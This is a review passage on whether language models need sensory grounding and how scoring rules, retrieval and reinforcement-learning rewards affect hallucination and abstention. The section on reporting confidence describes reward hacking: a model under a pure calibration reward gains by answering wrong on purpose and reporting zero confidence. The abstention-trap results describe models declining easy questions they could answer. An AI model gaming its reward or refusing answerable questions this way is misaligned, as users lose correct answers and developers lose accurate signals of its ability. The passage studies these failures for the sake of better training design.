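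In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) defends the view he took in the New York debate, that a system without senses could think about many things. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never sensed anything. It couldn't think about Barack Obama, because nothing would connect it to him. But if it could also read and write, it could pick up the name from people's sentences about Obama, much as most people learned it from the news. Chalmers uses this to rebut one argument against thinking machines, and doesn't claim that language models think.

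Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for reference. A model's internal state must carry information about something in the world, even indirectly, and training must have selected that state because it carries the information. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because a chain of testimony leads back to someone who has. A language model's training text extends that chain, which meets the first condition. They argue that rewarding a model for factual accuracy meets the second, because the reward then depends on how the world is.

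Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine that millions of people wear an implant from birth that records everything they perceive and do, and that a model learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. They expect this model to have access to far more information about how the world is structured than a text model has, but no more direct contact with the world, because it too would learn only from records of other people's lives. They conclude that senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. In a later blog post, they say that robot models are a more interesting case, because training selects internal states that help the robot's actions succeed.

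Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, deny that today's models are grounded at all, including those that take in images or control robots. In their framework, a person's situation $H$ is linked to the possible states of the world $W$ by experience:

$$x: H \to W$$

A language model has no such arrow. They argue that images, sensor readings and retrieved documents don't add one, because these only give the model more content to process. Models therefore avoid the grounding problem by relying on people who have already solved it.

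It isn't obvious why a camera image should count as mere content when the light on a person's retina leads to experience. Floridi and colleagues answer that people have rich bodily experience and belong to communities that can hold them responsible for what they say. This answer won't convince anyone who thinks reference doesn't require those things.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that any reference in language models comes from human practice, but that training can turn it into stable structures inside the model that researchers can find and manipulate. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

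### A liar's words are grounded

Someone can understand a sentence, and use its words to refer to real things, and still say something false. Suppose a boy knocks over a vase and tells his mother that the cat did it. He saw what happened, he understands what he is saying, and his words refer to a real cat and a real vase. He is lying rather than confabulating, because he knows the truth. A system can also avoid false statements without understanding its answers, as a question-and-answer database can if it returns no answer to any question it doesn't contain.

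Reference makes error possible, because a statement must be about something to be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that a system's accuracy doesn't affect whether it refers. For example, a prey animal may often detect predators that aren't there, because a false alarm is less harmful than a missed predator, but its internal states still represent predators. This kind of grounding therefore isn't evidence of truthfulness, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what it achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding.

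Floridi and colleagues do connect grounding with truthfulness, arguing that hallucinations are inevitable in models that have none. Under their definition, a model avoids hallucination in situation $h$ if every claim it makes is one that a well-informed person could draw from reliable content:

$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

In one of their examples of failure, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund rule that wasn't in the airline's policy. In the other, a customer-service chatbot for the payments company Klarna answered a question about writing Python code, which its support material didn't cover. The second answer counts as a hallucination even if the code is correct, because the definition concerns only whether a claim has support.

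But a model could meet this condition without experience, by quoting the right document. Floridi and colleagues themselves recommend better data, tools and verification to help models meet it on more questions. So even if they are right that models lack grounding, models can become more truthful without it.

### Evidence a model can consult

Training on sensory data teaches a model what is typical, but the model still needs evidence to describe a particular case accurately. A model trained on a million images of mugs can predict that a mug has a handle, but it needs an image of that mug to detect whether the handle is chipped. Learned patterns can also cause errors, as when a vision-language model reports a motorcycle that isn't in the picture because streets often have them. Ross, which trains a model to reconstruct the picture it was given, makes the model's answers depend more on that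 picture.

Text models usually get evidence through retrieval, in which the system searches for relevant documents and adds them to the question. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested small language models on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. They also trained the models by reinforcement learning with two rewards. The first gave 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The second differed only in giving 0 for "I don't know".

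The table shows average results for Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Reward | Documents | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| No extra training | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 59% |
| Right answers only | No | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 63% |
| Right answers only | Yes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 48% |
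| "I don't know" scores 0 | No | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |
| "I don't know" scores 0 | Yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 30% |

Without extra training, the documents helped Llama answer more questions correctly but didn't reduce its wrong answers, because fewer of its answers were "I don't know". Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, benefited more, and its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 46.5%. The new reward reduced Llama's wrong answers much more than the documents did, and the two together gave the lowest error rate.

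Retrieval also depends on the quality of the sources. Wei and colleagues warn that retrieved documents can be irrelevant or false and mislead the model. If an airline's website gives the wrong refund rule, a chatbot that repeats it accurately will still be wrong. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. They also note that a search may not help with a miscalculation, such as miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK. A short program could count the letters correctly, but no such tool exists for most questions about history or a patient's symptoms.

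### When does answering pay?

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that makes abstaining worthwhile. Each question comes with a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has probability $q$ of being right, its expected score is

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q(1-t) - (1-q)t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

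This is positive only when $q$ is greater than $t$, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

With $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer loses 9 points and the expected score is $10q - 9$. The table compares this with ordinary right-or-wrong grading ($t = 0$) and with a penalty of 1 point ($t = 0.5$). The last row shows a guess at the colour of the ball in the closed box, where six colours are equally likely.

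| Chance of being right | $t = 0$ | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| 1 in 6 | 0.17 | −0.67 | −7.33 |

Some school exams penalize wrong answers, as older versions of the SAT did. Kalai and colleagues want developers to add such penalties to the main benchmarks and state the threshold in each question. The right penalty depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which varies between users. Still, they think even a somewhat arbitrary threshold is fair if the model is told what it is. *TIAR* (2026) mentions a method in which the user sets the threshold, $t$, and abstaining earns $2t-1$ points. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1, answering is again the better choice only when $q$ exceeds $t$.

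However, the rule doesn't give the value of $q$. A model that estimates its chance of being right at 95% will answer when $t = 0.9$, but if it is right only 60% of the time, it will lose an average of 3 points per question.

### How reliable are the leading models?

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that takes off one point for each wrong answer, the same penalty as the rule sets at $t = 0.5$. Its questions cover business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67 out of 100, and answers 79% of questions correctly. These figures imply that it gets about 12% wrong and doesn't fully answer the other 9%.

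Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 gets the most questions right, but its net score and accuracy imply a rate of roughly 57% (12 out of 21), so it still tends to guess when it can't answer correctly.

A low hallucination rate can simply mean that a model often declines to answer. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, the similarly small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%.

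Which model is more useful depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. A cautious model might get 50% of the questions right, get 2% wrong and decline the rest, which is a hallucination rate of 4%. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it would score 48 against Claude Fable 5.2's 67. With a penalty of 9, it would score $50 - 18 = 32$, while Claude Fable 5.2 would score about $79 - 108 = -29$ with the same answers as before. Claude Fable 5.2 might do better if someone told it about the larger penalty, because it could decline more questions.

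Scores on *AA-Omniscience* have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went on to lead with 33, and GPT-6 Astra led a later version with 44. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so the rise to 67 understates the improvement. The scores don't show which changes in training caused the improvement.

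Artificial Analysis uses a harsher penalty in its version of a benchmark for legal work. A document that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Training, like benchmarks, can penalize wrong answers. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, the model answers each question several times, and training favours the answers that score above the average for that question. Suppose the reward scores wrong answers below "I don't know". If some attempts are wrong and the rest are "I don't know", training favours "I don't know". If at least one attempt is right, training favours the right answer. The model therefore learns to abstain mostly on questions it rarely gets right.

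This works better than just teaching a model to decline more often. In an older method, researchers find the questions that a model never answers correctly in 256 attempts and train it to say "I don't know" to them. Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B got 9.8% of questions right and 11.3% wrong after this training, compared with 18.6% right and 12.9% wrong with the new reward.

With documents, Llama still answered fewer questions correctly under the new reward, 44.4% compared with 52.2% when only right answers earned points. But its wrong answers fell from 47.7% to 18.8%, so it avoided nearly four wrong answers for each right one it lost. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a moderate reward for abstaining can reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

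A model can also learn to abstain far too often. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when most groups of attempts contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining then scores best in nearly every comparison, and the model may stop trying to answer before it has learned to answer better.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers trained the model on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions on which answering everything would lose points. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering, measured across 500 easy questions, fell from 100% to under 1%. When the researchers made it answer those questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. This happened in all three training runs.

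Penalties on the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones too. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. The model uses the same internal mechanism to decide whether to answer either kind, so learning to decline hard questions also affected how it handled easy ones.

The model then struggles to recover. In a simplified version of their theory, if $a$ is the probability of answering, the pressure on the model's readiness to answer, $v$, is

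$$a(1-a)\,\big[\,m - \beta(v - v_0)\,\big]$$

where $m$ is the average score for answering. The other term pulls the model back towards its original readiness $v_0$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull. At $a = 0.5$, the factor in front is 0.25. At $a = 0.001$ it is about 0.001, so the reward for good answers and the pull towards the original behaviour almost disappear together. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering stayed near zero for about 6,000 steps before recovering.

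Che and colleagues also show that a common training method, which rescales the rewards within each group of attempts, can remove the intended penalty for wrong answers. If one of eight attempts gives an answer and the other seven abstain, the rescaled reward for that answer has the same size whether a wrong answer loses 1 point or 9. The model then learns to answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, even if the developers wanted it to answer only when it was 90% sure.

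These results are compatible with those of Wei and colleagues, who used a penalty of only 1 point and let their models write refusals in free text. Che and colleagues made their model choose between answering and refusing with its first token, and they haven't tested refusals in free text.

### Reporting confidence separately

The solution Che and colleagues propose is to make the model answer every question during training and also report its confidence $c$. When people use the system, it shows only the answers whose confidence exceeds the chosen threshold. With $Y = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

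$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

The squared term encourages honest confidence. If an answer has probability $q$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when $c = q$.

Without the first term, a model could earn a higher reward by answering wrong on purpose. Suppose $\alpha = 0$ and the model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If it tries its best and reports a confidence of 0.3, it earns $1 - 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.79$ on average. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports a confidence of 0, it earns 1. With $\alpha = 2$, the honest attempt earns 1.39 on average, while the deliberate mistake still earns 1.

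*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows this problem in practice. After training with only the squared term, a model's accuracy fell from 31.2% to 0.6%. Its calibration error also fell, from 53 percentage points to less than 1, because it reported almost no confidence in its answers. A reward that combined correctness with a different calibration score raised accuracy to 72.5%, with a calibration error of 6 points.

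With $\alpha = 2$, the small model in the experiments by Che and colleagues was confident enough to answer about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. By the end of a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of questions, with 94% accuracy. The researchers measured confidence from the model's internal activity instead of asking the model how confident it was. They cite evidence that a model's stated confidence reflects its commitment to an answer more than its chance of being right.

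The same idea could help video models. A world model could attach a probability of one in six to the red ball it shows, and a planner that requires 90% confidence would then ignore the colour. Some existing video models output a confidence for each part of the picture, but it correlates only weakly with their errors.

### Looking before answering

Sensory data can reduce false statements most directly when a model uses them as evidence. Suppose a robot can open the box, look inside with its camera and name the ball's colour correctly 98% of the time. With $t = 0.9$, guessing without looking earns −7.33 points on average, saying "I can't tell" earns 0, and looking first earns $10 \times 0.98 - 9 = 0.8$. Looking is therefore worthwhile if the time and effort it takes are worth less than 0.8 points.

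Looking is worth almost as much under right-or-wrong grading, where it raises the expected score from 0.17 to 0.98. The scoring rule matters more when the box is locked, because saying so then scores better than guessing only if the penalty for wrong answers is large enough.

This advantage comes from having a camera, not from learning to predict video, so a vision-language model trained only to predict text could also look in the box. The camera helps with anything the robot can go and see, such as whether the bottle it was told to fetch is on the table. But looking helps only if the image affects the answer, and robot models sometimes repeat a learned movement regardless of what the camera shows.

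Sensory prediction could still help a robot decide when to look. If a world model's predictions show the ball in six different colours, opening the box is probably worthwhile. But a world model trained mostly on successful grasps may predict success every time, which would give the robot no reason to check whether it is holding anything.
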